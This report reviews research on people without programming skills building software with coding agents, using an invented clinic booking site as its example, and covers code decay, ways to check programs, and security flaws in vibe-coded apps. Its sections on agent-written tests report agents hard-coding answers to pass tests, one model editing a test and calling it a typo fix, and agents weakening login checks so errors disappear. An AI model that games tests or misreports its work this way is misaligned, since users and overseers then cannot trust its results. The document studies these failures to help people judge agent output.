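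Individual figures are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's figure depends on how METR scored runs in which it judged that the model had cheated. The figure is 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 if they count as successes. Both models' results came from METR's older set of tasks, which was unreliable above 16 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

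A freelancer might need a week to build the clinic's booking site, but the manager can't assume that GPT-6 Astra has an even chance of getting it right. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and precisely described, and a program can check the result. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when somebody judges the work as a whole. The November update added more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker on work that called for judgement. The manager will also keep asking for changes after the first week.

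### Repeated changes to the same code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents keep extending their own programs. It divided 36 problems into 196 stages and revealed one stage at a time. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching Python code and later has to add other programming languages. If the agent designed its search around the peculiarities of Python, it then has to rework much of the program.

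GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, but it passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages, and no model completed all the stages of any problem. This standard is strict, because the tests cover unusual cases and one early fault can count against every later stage. Counting only the tests of each new stage's basic functions, GPT-5.5 passed 66.8% of the stages. A user who tried only the new feature would therefore often have been satisfied with a program that was failing elsewhere.

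The code also got worse. Orlanski and colleagues found that the share of a program's complexity in functions (named blocks of code) that were already complicated rose in 77% of the runs. Duplicated or needlessly long code increased in 75.5%. Human programmers' code also declines, but the agents' code was worse on both measures and deteriorated faster than the code in 473 human projects. Telling agents to write cleaner code improved their initial code but did not slow its decline. It also raised the cost of each stage by 12.1% on average and slightly reduced the number of correct results.

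Agents also break features that already work. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) tested agents on 98 tasks from the histories of seven established open-source projects. Its score combines how much new functionality works with how well existing functionality keeps working. Models that scored above 80% on isolated tasks reached at most 38.03% when each task built on their own earlier work. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The agents kept adding features at a steady pace but broke older ones faster than they repaired them, and the unrepaired faults eventually blocked later work.

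Later tasks may be harder, which would also lower the scores. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by having an agent do each later task twice, once starting from code that human developers had changed and once from code that the agent itself had changed. The study covered five coding systems, two models (GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash) and 100 sequences of three changes each. An attempt counted as a success only if the new feature and all the earlier ones passed their tests.

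| Condition of the agent's own code at the start | Success from the agent's code | Success from the developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| At least one earlier test already fails (68% of cases) | 1.9% | 23.7% |
| All earlier tests pass (32% of cases) | 56.6% | 54.3% |

Code written by an agent was thus as good a starting point as the developers' code when everything in it still worked. Faults left by earlier changes caused the trouble. Part of the large gap in the first row is automatic, because an unfixed old fault counts as a failure. But old faults also interfered with the new work. Even when only the new task was counted, agents succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own faulty code.

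This seems to conflict with the decline that Orlanski and colleagues measured, but untidy code can still work, and three small changes may be too few for untidiness to matter. Half of the projects that Pan and colleagues used had fewer than about 1,750 lines of code, and a typical change affected 17 lines. Their best combination kept all three changes working in only 24% of the sequences. None of the three studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which would probably score higher.

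Asking an agent to "improve" finished code can also add vulnerabilities. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla et al., 2025) reports that over ten rounds of improvement, later rounds introduced vulnerabilities at a higher rate than early ones. Models asked to make the code safer often fixed the obvious faults and added subtler ones. The code also looked more sophisticated after each round, which could reassure a user who can't judge it.

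*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 96 series of revisions by GPT-4o. The degradation rate was 28.6% even when the instructions explicitly asked for stronger protection. GPT-4o is several generations old, and in these experiments the model kept revising code without strong outside checks. A current agent that runs tests between rounds may do better.

### One login fix on the booking site

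Suppose patients complain that the clinic's site keeps logging them out on their phones. The manager reports this to the agent, which changes how the server recognises logged-in patients. Each page used to send the server a token, a coded proof of identity. The agent replaces the token with a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends automatically. It updates the login and booking pages, and both work when the manager tries them on her phone.

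The agent has overlooked the cancellation page, which still sends the old token. The server no longer accepts that token, so every cancellation fails. Nobody notices for four days, until a patient rings the clinic because she can't cancel.

The manager opens a new conversation and types "cancelling doesn't work". The agent builds a new cancellation function with its own copy of the clinic's rules, such as requiring 24 hours' notice and releasing the slot to other patients. It could have traced the fault to the login change and corrected one line. (A worse repair would let anybody cancel any appointment without logging in.) The manager cancels a test appointment on the site, and it works.

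The old function is still there, and the links in the confirmation emails still lead to it. A month later, the agent notices that those links are failing and repairs them, which leaves the site and the email links with separate copies of the rules. When the manager then asks for 48 hours' notice, the agent changes only the newer copy, which the site uses. The change works when she tries it, as the result of every earlier request did, but patients who cancel through the email link still need to give only one day's notice.

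The example is invented, but Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe similar events in their own projects in *Vibe Coding in Practice: Flow, Technical Debt, and Guidelines for Sustainable Use*. In one, an AI tool switched the login method of one part of a system from tokens to cookies, and the parts that depended on it began refusing access. In another, a page showed the wrong results, and each request for a repair added hundreds of lines of code without fixing the problem. The developers finally read the code themselves and found a simple mismatch between the page and the server. These experiences come from one team and don't show how often such problems occur, but the developers were experienced, and the manager in the example could not have made that last repair.

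### Signs that a user can see

Most of this damage is in the code, but some of it shows on the screen:

- A feature that used to work fails after a request about something else.
- A fault returns after the agent has reported it fixed.
- Two parts of the site disagree. For example, the calendar offers a slot that the booking form refuses, or the notice period depends on where the patient clicks.
- A small request leads to a large change, with new pages, settings or debugging panels that nobody asked for.
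- Similar requests take longer and cost more than they did at first.

These signs are inferences from the experiments and developers' accounts, since the researchers measured code, not what users notice. Rising cost is probably the weakest sign. In the tests by Orlanski and colleagues, the average cost of a stage more than doubled from the beginning to the end of a problem, but the later stages also involved different work. Pan and colleagues found almost no difference in token use when an agent succeeded from both starting points.

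Seeing no errors is weak evidence that the software works. The broken cancellation page went unnoticed for four days because nobody used it, and an automated test would have caught it only if somebody had written one for cancellations.

### Continuing, going back or starting again

When the manager finds that cancellations have stopped working, she can ask the agent to repair the current version, restore a saved version, or rebuild the site from scratch.

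Continuing to build makes sense while everything works, since the agents in the study by Pan and colleagues did as well on their own working code as on the developers'. The evidence is less clear once something is broken. The 1.9% success rate does not measure how often agents can repair a fault, because nobody asked them to repair earlier faults. In *Asuka-Bench*, where a tester described each visible failure, the agents' websites improved from round to round, so a clear report of the fault is worth trying. If the first repairs fail or break something else, the experience of Waseem and colleagues suggests that further requests may only bury the original fault under more code.

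A user can easily continue a build in a new conversation. Doing so removes misleading history, which helped the older models that Sinha and colleagues tested, but it leaves the code unchanged. In studies by Orlanski and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, old faults persisted even though every task started in a new session.

A saved version, which programmers call a commit, is a copy of the project's files at one moment. App builders usually offer a list of earlier versions to return to. Of the three choices, going back to the last version in which everything worked has the best support, although the evidence is indirect because Pan and colleagues never had an agent undo its changes. They found that the same agent, given the same task, succeeded far more often when it started from working code than from code with old faults in it. Whether people or agents had written the working code made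 no measurable difference.

On the booking site, the manager could return to the version from before the login change and ask for that change again, this time specifying that booking, cancelling and rescheduling must all still work. She would lose any other changes made since then. She also has to know which earlier version worked, and she can only be as sure of that as her checks at the time allow. Restoring older files usually doesn't change the live bookings, but the older code may not work with a database that has changed since.

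The case for starting again is weaker. A new attempt can succeed where an earlier one failed. This sometimes happened with GPT-5 on a third of METR's tasks, but it failed every attempt at another third, where a rebuild would have been wasted. The manager would at least begin with a much better description of what she wants, including the notice period and the email links. In *Asuka-Bench*, however, a few rounds of corrections improved a site more than a full specification at the start. None of these experiments compared rebuilding with repairing a program that had already deteriorated over many changes.

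A rebuild is easiest before the site opens. Once patients are using it, the agent also has to move their appointments to the new version, and it may lose or misread some of them.

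## Checking a program without reading its code

The manager can go back to a working version only if she knows which versions worked. She also needs to know whether the site works when the agent says it is ready for patients. She has to judge the program by using it, comparing it with what she asked for, or relying on someone else's opinion, including the agent's.

### How often people check

*From Prompting to Verification*, a later study by the researchers who collected 518 accounts of vibe coding, surveyed 162 vibe coders, with equal numbers of non-developers, novices and professional developers. All three groups tended to agree that the code was useful for prototypes but often flawed.

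Professionals, novices and non-developers differed in how often they said they checked a program before using it. About 45% of the professionals answered "always", and about 45% of the novices answered "often". The non-developers' answers were spread over the lower frequencies, and only in their group did anyone answer "never". The non-developers also agreed more than the other groups that they sometimes gave up on a fault because they couldn't understand the code.

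The respondents described their own habits in a single online questionnaire, and some may have exaggerated how careful they are. They may also have meant different things by "checking", since a professional may read every line while a non-developer may click through a few pages. On other questions, such as whether they tested or reviewed code carefully, the groups did not differ significantly. When the researchers controlled for how much people used AI and how much they programmed without it, a person's group no longer predicted how often they checked. People who programmed more without AI checked more often. But the estimates were imprecise, so the analysis doesn't rule out a real difference between the groups.

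Other evidence suggests that many people with more training don't check thoroughly either. Fawzy and colleagues' earlier collection of accounts included 132 descriptions of how, or whether, people checked code. People skipped testing and review in 36% of these, simply trusted the code in 18%, and left the checking to the AI in 10%. Only 29% described testing or editing by hand. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of the scientists who described their checks said they ran the code to see whether it worked. Only 19.4% said they read it, and 2.8% said they used automated tests.

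### What running a program can show

The manager can test for double bookings by opening the site in two browser windows, booking nine o'clock in one, and then trying to book it in the other. If both bookings are confirmed, she has found a fault. If the site refuses the second, she knows only that it handled this case correctly. It could still double-book two patients who press the button in the same second, if the server checks both requests before it stores either. That timing is hard to reproduce by hand.

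Ordinary trials can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one booking in a hundred at random, 20 test bookings have an 82% chance of missing it. The user would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Some faults never appear on the screen in normal use. When a patient opens a page listing his appointments, the page requests his records from the server. The server should check that they belong to the person logged in. If it doesn't, the page looks the same, because it requests only his own records. The manager could use the site every day without noticing that one patient can fetch another's name, phone number and complaint.

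Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, tested how often working code is insecure. Claude Fable 5 attempted 200 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. It passed the functional tests on 59.8% of the tasks but the security tests on only 19.0%, so on at least four tasks in ten the code worked but was insecure. The tasks deliberately focused on security, Endor Labs sells security products, and Anthropic has released newer models since June 2026. The gap may be smaller on an ordinary website, but a user would not discover it by running the site.

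### Checks that need no programming

An acceptance test is a series of actions with an expected result. The manager can write one for each of her acceptance criteria before she tries the program. The table shows how this check and four others might work on a test copy of the site with invented patients.

| Check | Example on the booking site | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | Book a slot, move the appointment, cancel it, and see whether both slots are free again | Sequences of actions that nobody tried |
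| Wrong input | Enter a date in the past, or leave the phone number blank | Input that reaches the server without passing through the form |
| Second account | Log in as another invented patient and look for the first one's appointments | Records that the server would release but no page displays |
| Comparison with the specification | Go through every written requirement, including the notice period for cancellations | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
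| Professional review | Pay a developer to read the server's rules and database settings | Faults the reviewer misses, and any later changes |

Acceptance tests have the best support, though it is indirect. *Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury et al., 2025) describes earlier work in which people gave an AI system example inputs and the outputs they expected, then ran the code against those examples. Good examples improved the code more than programming expertise or clarifying questions from the model did. This is encouraging for the manager, who knows exactly what should happen when a patient cancels too late. However, a few examples describe a calculation better than they describe a website, where the right response also depends on what other patients have done.

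The main reason to try wrong inputs is that faults tend to occur in how programs handle them. In *Asuka-Bench*, handling of bad input was among the main problems that remained after three rounds of correction. Checking with a second account can expose a page that openly displays somebody else's appointment, but not the hidden fault described above. Researchers don't appear to have measured how many faults non-programmers find with either check. Fawzy and colleagues cite a study by Feldman and Anderson in which people without training produced basic programs but struggled to tell whether the code was correct.

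A user can check a program against a specification only if the specification does more than describe what the program already does. If the manager asks the agent to write one after the build, the agent may list half-hour appointments as a requirement just because the program uses them. Her original notes are better evidence of what she wanted. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, 7.5% of the scientists did something similar by comparing the program's output with a result they already had.

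A professional reviewer can examine the server and the database, which the manager never sees, but not every programmer can judge security. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants completed two security tasks and knew that the researchers would evaluate their solutions for security, but none of the solutions was fully secure, with or without AI. *From Prompting to Verification* cites observations that people reviewing AI-written code tend to scan its overall structure without examining the details. The manager would therefore need somebody with security experience and enough time to read the code closely. An AI reviewer costs less, but it may misunderstand the task in the same way as the agent that wrote the code.

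No experiment seems to have measured how much a paid review improves an application built by a non-technical user. A review also covers only one version of the application. If the agent changes the login method the following week, the approval no longer covers that part.

### Tests that the agent writes

Coding agents often write automated tests, which are small programs that run part of the application and compare the result with an expected one. These tests can run after every change, but a user who cannot read code may see only a message such as "48 tests passed".

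The number of passing tests means little unless the user knows where the expected results came from. Suppose an agent writes a clinic's booking calendar on the assumption that every appointment lasts half an hour. On the same assumption, it writes a test that books nine o'clock and checks that half past nine is free. The test passes, and it would still pass if the nine o'clock patient needed an hour-long assessment. The site would then offer the second half of that hour to somebody else.

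*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that when AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. It cites a survey in which developers rarely wrote tests before asking AI for code. It also describes unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time, as a poor fit for many non-technical users.

Even tests that somebody else has written can give a misleading result. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. The visible tests checked features one by one, and a hidden set checked the same features in combination, without adding requirements. On the booking site, visible tests might check booking, moving and cancelling separately, while a hidden test would have one patient do all three and then check that the slots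 were free.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones were often much worse. The researchers measured the gap between the two pass rates in percentage points:

- On tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap was 21 points.
- On tasks with more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, which means an agent passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.
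- The gap in the worse runs (the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program.

Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and the tasks included databases and operating systems. A clinic's booking site is probably closer in size to the smaller tasks. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent optimised for passing the tests rather than for what the user wanted. That label is probably too broad, since an agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would leave the same gap. Either way, the manager ends up with a faulty program. The result supports testing whole sequences, such as booking, moving and then cancelling, as well as single buttons.

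### Code made to fit the tests

At least one agent in *SpecBench* deliberately gamed the tests. Its task was to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The agent instead wrote 2,900 lines of code that recognised the test inputs and returned stored answers. The program passed the visible tests but would have been useless for any other input.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, measured how often current models special-case tests, which means adding code that gives the expected answer for one test but would be wrong as a general rule. The study used small programming tasks that nobody could solve honestly, so any program that passed had cheated. In half of the tasks, one test expected a wrong result. This is like a test of addition that requires 3 + 4 to equal 8, which a program can pass only by returning 8 for those two numbers and adding normally otherwise.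 In the other half, the tests contradicted each other.

| Model | Passed with one wrong test | Passed with contradictory tests | All impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |

Haiku, the smallest of the three models, had the lowest rate, so more capable models were not consistently more honest. All the passes came from special cases in the code rather than from altered test files, which the agents had permission to edit.

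Other models have altered tests. Ghosh notes that frontier models did so in the earlier study that introduced these impossible tasks. In his own pilot, the small model Qwen3.5-4B edited the contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs when its instructions did not forbid it. In some reports it wrote that it had "fixed a typo". After Ghosh forbade such edits and told the model to report if the tests could not all pass, it did so in all 12 runs.

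These rates do not apply to ordinary work, because the agents in this experiment could not have passed the tests without cheating. But a non-technical user can set an impossible task without knowing it. If the manager insists that the confirmation email pass its test, but the site has no password for the email service, the agent might make the program report that it sent a message when it sent nothing.

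Ghosh also found that the models disclosed much more when asked for a report. Across the main experiment and a pilot, the three Claude models cheated 55 times. Sonnet and Opus accounted for 52 of these cheats and never mentioned the special case while they worked. Afterwards, Ghosh asked each model to report to the user what it had changed, why, and anything else the user should know. All 55 reports disclosed the special case. According to one report, the program passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". The manager might not understand that sentence, but "only because" would give her a reason to ask what it meant.

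An agent can disclose a shortcut it took on purpose more easily than a mistake it has not noticed. Codex reported in good faith that its work was finished, but its tests were based on a misreading of the task. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that his data could not be recovered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it has completed a task. This is the company's own assessment, and even an honest report can omit mistakes the agent has not noticed.

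### Summaries, sources and flowcharts

Agents can also show their work in more detail, but this does not necessarily help people find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an agent that looks up information in a web browser. All participants worked for a large technology company and had some familiarity with agents.

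In a first study of 12 people, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The agent displayed its steps and screenshots, yet 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The researchers then tested three shorter displays with 12 people, who had to decide whether an agent's answer was correct. A specification summary listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. A citation summary explained the answer in text, with links to the supporting screenshots. A flowchart showed the steps the agent had taken.

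| Display | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification summary | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |
| Citation summary | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because the steps it shows can be sensible even if the agent carried one out badly. A list of assumptions draws attention to decisions the user never made. On the booking site, "every appointment lasts 30 minutes" would stand out in such a list, but the user might miss it in a diagram that runs from calendar to form to email.

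The ranking is tentative because each percentage in the first column comes from only 23 judgements, and the best and worst displays were only six judgements apart. Each display also had its own tasks, and some may have been easier. No one has yet repeated the comparison with software or with people who are new to agents. The specification summary took the longest to review.

In a third study, the researchers combined the specification summary with the agent's full record and tested this display on 12 new people. Participants correctly judged 77% of the answers with the combined display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference of two judgements in 48. They also found errors somewhat faster with the combined display. But they were more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer, with an average confidence of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 using the ordinary display.

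Green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this. The researchers made the display by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick. If an app builder shows the manager a list of completed requirements, she needs to know whether each tick comes from an independent test or from the agent's report.

### Trust in code that looks right

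Concern about overtrust goes back to an experiment by Perry and colleagues in 2022, when AI coding assistants were far weaker. Compared with participants who had no assistant, those who had one often wrote less secure code and were more confident in it, according to *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026). *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* adds that participants with an assistant often rated insecure solutions as secure, which it calls a false sense of security.

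Later studies suggest that people are overconfident without AI too. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, most participants were confident about their insecure code, whether or not they had used AI. On one task, three people working without AI and one working with it admitted that their solution was insecure. On the other task, five people without AI and two with it did. People with less programming experience tended to judge the security of their code less accurately, but the difference was not statistically significant.

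*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) found only small differences in how secure participants thought their code was. Their average rating was 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with the free version of Google's Gemini and 5.48 with the paid one. They trusted the code to work more than to be secure. Twelve participants said they trusted Gemini's suggestions because it explained them well. A non-technical user has little besides the explanation to go on, and a model can explain faulty code as fluently as correct code.

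Students are now more cautious than earlier research suggested. In *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), only about one in five expressed any trust in the security of AI-generated code. Two of those who did explained that "The code is working". The manager would make the same mistake if she approved the site because bookings went through.

Warnings can help people who are able to act on them. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which security prompts and guidelines made developers less likely to use insecure code from ChatGPT, though the setting was artificial because the researchers had manipulated ChatGPT's answers. But *From Prompting to Verification* cites research in which users without training often failed to find errors in AI-generated code even after an explicit warning to look for them.

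## Security faults in the code agents write

A clinic's booking site can pass every check the manager knows how to make and still let strangers read patients' records. Security specialists usually sort such vulnerabilities by the OWASP Top 10, a non-profit group's list of the main risks to web applications. Three of its categories, along with exposed credentials, cover much of what could go wrong at the clinic.

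### Four kinds of vulnerability on the booking site

Broken access control means a program lets people see or do things they shouldn't be able to. When a patient opens the page with his appointments, the server has to check that the records are his. An agent can leave out this check without anyone noticing, because the page it wrote requests only that patient's records. The agent may also hide a feature instead of protecting it. If the "cancel" button appears only on the right patient's screen but the server accepts cancellations from anyone, a stranger who contacts the server directly can cancel any appointment.

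Injection happens when a program treats a user's text as instructions. The booking form asks patients for a line about what hurts, and the server should store their answers as plain text. If the code instead pastes the line into a database command, a malicious visitor can write text that makes the database reveal or delete records. A message can also contain code that runs in the manager's browser while she is logged in, unless the page that displays the message disables it. Standard protections exist against both attacks, but the site looks the same with or without them when a patient types an ordinary answer such as "left knee".

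Authentication establishes who a visitor is, while access control decides what that visitor may do. Authentication fails if the site logs people in without checking their passwords, or gets the check backwards. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes an application that gave anonymous visitors full access and shut out registered users. Other failures are much harder to notice. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a password check that an agent wrote for Django, a widely used set of tools for building websites. The check worked, but it responded faster for some existing accounts than for names that did not exist, so an attacker could work out that those accounts were real.

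Credentials leak when the agent stores them where outsiders can read them. The clinic's server needs a key to send text messages through an outside company. If the agent writes that key into the booking page, every visitor's browser downloads it. If it writes the key into the project's files and the manager later publishes them on a code-sharing site, anyone can copy it. The reminders still arrive, so she may learn of the leak only when she gets a bill for thousands of messages she didn't send.

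### Missing database rules in Lovable-built sites

The best-documented case from an app builder is a failure of access control. In early 2025, Lovable built pages that ran in the visitor's browser and directly contacted a database run by another company, Supabase. The pages used a key that every visitor's browser received. Palmer (2025) explains in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that Supabase makes this key public by design, so its exposure was not the fault.

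The protection has to come from row-level security, which is a set of database rules that set who may read or change each row of a table. On the booking site, each row would hold one appointment, and a rule could let patients read only the rows linked to their own accounts. Without such a rule, anyone with the public key can read the whole table. Many sites built with Lovable had no rules or inadequate ones.

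Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable. On 20 March 2025 he noticed the problem in Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal web pages. He could read the email addresses of about 500 users. The next day, he and a colleague scanned the home pages of 1,645 applications from Lovable's own showcase and found inadequate rules in 170 of them (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys for paid services. Two months later, Palmer could still add a record to Linkable's database, and he marked it as paid without paying.

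The true share may have been higher, since the scan covered only home pages and did not log in anywhere. Because it was automatic, the scan also could not detect whether an owner meant some of the data to be public. The finding came from a competitor, but *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that another engineer also found exposed data, taking 47 minutes to find people's debts, home addresses and secret keys on sites that Lovable recommended.

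The fault's official identifier is CVE-2025-48757. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Lovable disputes it on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Yet in April 2025 Lovable told users that a site built with its product was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", as Albergotti reports, although it also suggested a human review for sensitive data. The security scan it introduced that month checked whether rules existed but not whether they were correct.

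Users who don't know that database rules exist can hardly take responsibility for them. Experts also find the rules difficult. Alex Stamos, then head of information security at SentinelOne, told Albergotti that applications should fetch data on the user's behalf instead of letting browsers reach the database directly. He said direct access can be safe, but "the odds of doing it correctly are extremely low". The official record covers Lovable only up to 15 April 2025, so it does not describe the current product.

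### An audit of 200 published applications

Unlike Palmer's scan, which looked for one fault from the outside, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, read the code of 200 applications and looked for every kind of fault. Their audit is the source of the figure of more than 90% that Jha and colleagues cite.

Vibe-coded applications aren't labelled as such, so the researchers searched GitHub, a site where people store and share code, for files and markers that Claude Code and Lovable leave behind. They found 74,800 projects. Dropping tutorials, projects with almost no documentation, and those that were very small or very large left 38,078. The researchers then kept only projects in which AI had made the first saved version, at least 90% of the later changes, and at least 90% of the lines of code. That left 9,041 applications. The median one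 had 8,254 lines of code, and its owner had finished changing it after just over eight days.

Of these applications, 8,695 were for the web, and 984 of those were publicly accessible online. The researchers drew 200 of the 984 at random.

Two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, then audited each application twice, following a different set of published security instructions each time. They produced 11,150 reports, many of which described the same fault in different words. Merging the duplicates left 2,125 candidates. Another agent checked whether an outsider could reach each fault, sending a harmless request to the live site where possible. This reduced the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers examined these and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

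The researchers found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the 200 applications (91.0%), and the median among those 182 was six. They rated 18.47% of the vulnerabilities critical and 47.30% high. Broken access control was the most common type, affecting 64% of the applications, followed by injection (54%) and failed authentication (51.5%). One of the audited sites, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information through broken access control.

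The count seems fairly reliable. Two outside specialists reviewed 20 of the projects without seeing the results and found nothing that the audit had missed. The same method found 95.7% of the known, deliberate faults in Juice Shop, a practice application. Smaller applications had fewer vulnerabilities, averaging 2.1 in those with up to 5,000 lines and 12.4 in those with more than 20,000. The clinic's site might well be at the lower end, though only 15 of the 200 applications were that small, and they had more vulnerabilities per line.

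It is less clear who built these applications. Deng and colleagues selected applications that were written by AI and had public code, and neither criterion depends on the builder's skill. A professional's weekend project written by Claude Code would qualify, and so would the clinic manager's application. The sample excludes app-builder customers who never put their code on GitHub. Some owners may have published their code because the application was only an experiment, in which case the sample could have more security faults than the sites that businesses depend on.

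The audit also had no comparison group of applications written by people, so it can't show how many fewer vulnerabilities a human programmer would have left. Deng and colleagues print OWASP's much lower general rates (3.74% of applications for broken access control) beside their own, but warn against comparing the two directly because the methods differ so much. Their results do show that serious vulnerabilities are normal in published applications of this kind.

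### How the vulnerabilities got into the code

For each vulnerability, two of the researchers read the code, its history and any comments, and wrote down how it seemed to have arisen. They identified eight failure modes.

| How the vulnerability arose | Share | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated security rule | 55.5% | A page displayed text from an outside service without disabling any code in it |
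| Design meant for a demonstration | 14.7% | The program kept secret access tokens in the browser, in an encoding that anyone can reverse |
| Change not carried through | 9.3% | The agent added an access check to a new part of the server but left 11 older functions open |
| Fix that weakens a check | 8.4% | To get round a login error, the agent added a second way in, with the password written in the code |
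| Security step left to the user | 6.1% | The program exported copies of its database, and the user published them along with the code |
| Forgotten task | 4.2% | A note said to add the password check later, and the live site logged people in without one |
| Invented technical detail | 1.1% | The code called an encryption function that does not exist, and the program kept running without effective encryption |
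| Insecure instruction | 0.8% | The project's instruction file told the agent to put a secret key in the code, disguised by shifting its characters |

More than half of the vulnerabilities came from rules that the application needed but nobody had stated. The manager asks for a page where patients can see their appointments. She doesn't add that they must not see anyone else's, because a receptionist would know that without being told. An experienced web developer would add this rule without being asked, and agents often, but not always, do the same.

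Fixes that weaken a check can start with an ordinary complaint. If the manager reports that patients can't log in, the agent may loosen the login check because that is the quickest way to make the error disappear. She then tries the login and sees that it works. Deng and colleagues rated 77% of the vulnerabilities from such fixes high or critical. Vulnerabilities from forgotten tasks were less common but even more serious, with 90% rated high or critical. A programmer might have searched the code for notes about unfinished work before publishing it, but the manager would not know that there were any.

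The repeated modifications described earlier can add vulnerabilities if, for example, the agent adds a protection in one place but not everywhere it is needed. In the invented clinic example, the login fix broke the cancellation page. If the page had instead kept working without the new protection, nobody would have called the clinic to complain.

The shares are less certain than the counts because the researchers had the code but not the conversations that produced it, so they had to infer what the user had asked for. They say they could recognise an insecure instruction only if somebody had left it in the project. The true share is therefore probably above 0.8%, and users may have told the agent to ignore some of the rules that the researchers classed as unstated.

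### Replaying 70 of the vulnerabilities

Deng and colleagues also tested whether agents would repeat their mistakes. They selected 70 of the vulnerabilities, covering every failure mode except invented details, which are hard to reproduce. For each one, they restored the project to its state before the vulnerability appeared and asked an agent for the same feature. They then checked the new code by hand for the same or a similar vulnerability.

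The baseline condition used GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three models in its family, and a short request of the kind a non-expert would write. Each of the seven other conditions changed one thing from the baseline. The experiment ran every condition three times for each of the 70 vulnerabilities, making 210 runs per condition and 1,680 in total.

| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the vulnerability returned | Share |
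|---|---|---|
| Request says "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Agent has a security-hardening skill | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| None (baseline) | 54 | 25.7% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical request | 96 | 45.7% |

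The top row is the most useful result for the manager, because she can type "ready for production" without knowing what it involves. The phrase worked about as well as the skill, a published file of security instructions that somebody has to install. It helped especially with unstated rules, which agents broke in 6.1% of runs with the phrase and 24.2% without it. Apparently the agents often knew these rules but did not treat them as part of the job until the request implied that they were.

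In 90 of the 434 runs where the vulnerability returned (20.7%), the agent had explicitly recognised the risk and still delivered insecure code. It often wrote a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the fault. A comment in the code doesn't help the manager, who never opens it. A warning in the agent's closing message might help her, if she knows that it describes a fault in her site and not a general precaution.

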